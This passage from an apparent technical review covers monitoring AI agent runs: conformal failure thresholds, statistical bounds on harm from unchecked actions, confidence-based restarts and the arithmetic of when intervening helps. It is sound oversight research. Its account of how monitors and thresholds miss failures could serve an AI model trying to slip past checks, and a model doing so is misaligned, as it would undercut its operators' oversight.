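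With 99 failed runs, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new failed run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, its score has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or useless. With a random score, the software would catch 90% of failures by flagging about 90% of all runs, so the operator also has to check how many successful runs it flags.

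If the model or the kinds of requests change, exchangeability may no longer hold, and the threshold may then catch fewer than 90% of failures.

Steps within one run also tend to fail together. A log of 100 runs with 20 steps each contains 2,000 steps but may hold little more information than 100 independent cases.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the cost with a related guarantee, which limits the average harm from actions that the agent executes without a check. For each of K candidate thresholds, they add a safety margin to the average harm observed in n past actions:

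observed harm + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable average harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 20 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.036 for 2,000 independent actions and 0.163 for 100. Treating all the steps in the log as independent would make the margin less than a quarter of what it should be.

The method uses only one random step from each run. Even with 40,000 simulated runs, the margin was about 0.010, twice the true average harm of 0.0048 when the agent used no threshold. The method could not certify a limit much below 0.014. Few operators have that many marked runs, so they often cannot obtain a guarantee this strict.

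Even a valid guarantee for each step gives only a weak guarantee for the whole run, because a 1% chance of a harmful error at each of 20 steps can add up to a 20% chance over the run. Treating each run as one case is often simpler, and separate runs may be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not.

### Restarting a run or interrupting it

Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on stated confidence during research tasks. With AUQ, the agent pauses when its confidence falls below 0.8, then reflects and replans until its confidence rises or it runs out of steps. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run first. If its final confidence is below 0.9, it is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again, making at most ten attempts.

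The step counts included reflection and restarts. At a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy than reflecting for both models on all three benchmarks, and each further attempt improved accuracy. The methods differ in more than timing, since a restart also clears away the failed search and rules out an answer. The comparison did not include random restarts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence score. All the tasks were read-only, which made restarting safe.

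Predicting a failure accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94, although the 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most 4 percentage points.

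Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple calculation. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56, so intervening helps only if more than 82% of runs fail. About 89% did, and the best intervention raised the success rate on the full set of 202 tasks by 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of d is rough, because so few runs succeeded.

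On HotpotQA, the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would fail could raise Qwen3-8B's success rate from 57.0% to 64.7%, which limits how much better prediction could help. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise the rate to 68.0%, though no real score is accurate enough to do this every time.

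The same calculation helps explain why restarts did well in Li and colleagues' experiment. 88% of the runs flagged at the end, at a threshold of 0.9, had failed. Even if restarting these runs spoiled every correct answer, it would help overall if it fixed more than 14% of the failures. Only 68% of the runs flagged halfway through, at a threshold of 0.8, went on to fail, so an equally disruptive intervention would have to fix more than 47% of the failures.

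Lin and colleagues use the term "intervention advantage" for how much intervening now would change the outcome. The advantage can be zero even when a run is certain to fail, for example if the customer wants a refund for an order that doesn't exist. Vasudev and colleagues recommend that operators estimate the benefit by running 50 to 100 safe tasks with and without the intervention.

The table suggests a starting point for five common situations.

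| Situation | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Use stated confidence from one run. If a second run is affordable, average it with agreement. | Del and colleagues found that the combination over two runs beat either signal alone over eight on 14 of 17 tasks. |
| Long report | Use a probe to flag invented names and dates. Without access to activations, check each claim against up to five new versions. | Obeso and colleagues' probes beat semantic entropy on long text. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim support ranked claims better than stated confidence for all five models. |
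| Read-only search | Let the run finish, then restart it if the final stated confidence is low. | Li and colleagues found that restarts beat reflection for two models on three benchmarks. |
| Irreversible action | Repeat the lookups, compare the proposed actions without executing them, and ask a person to approve those with a high expected loss. | Zhang and colleagues support approval only in simulation. Bouchard and Chauhan found next-action agreement too weak to rely on alone. |
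| Unfamiliar domain | Use agreement among samples instead of a probe trained elsewhere, and mark new cases before setting a threshold. | In Yang and colleagues' results, agreement beat probes from other domains on six of seven datasets. |
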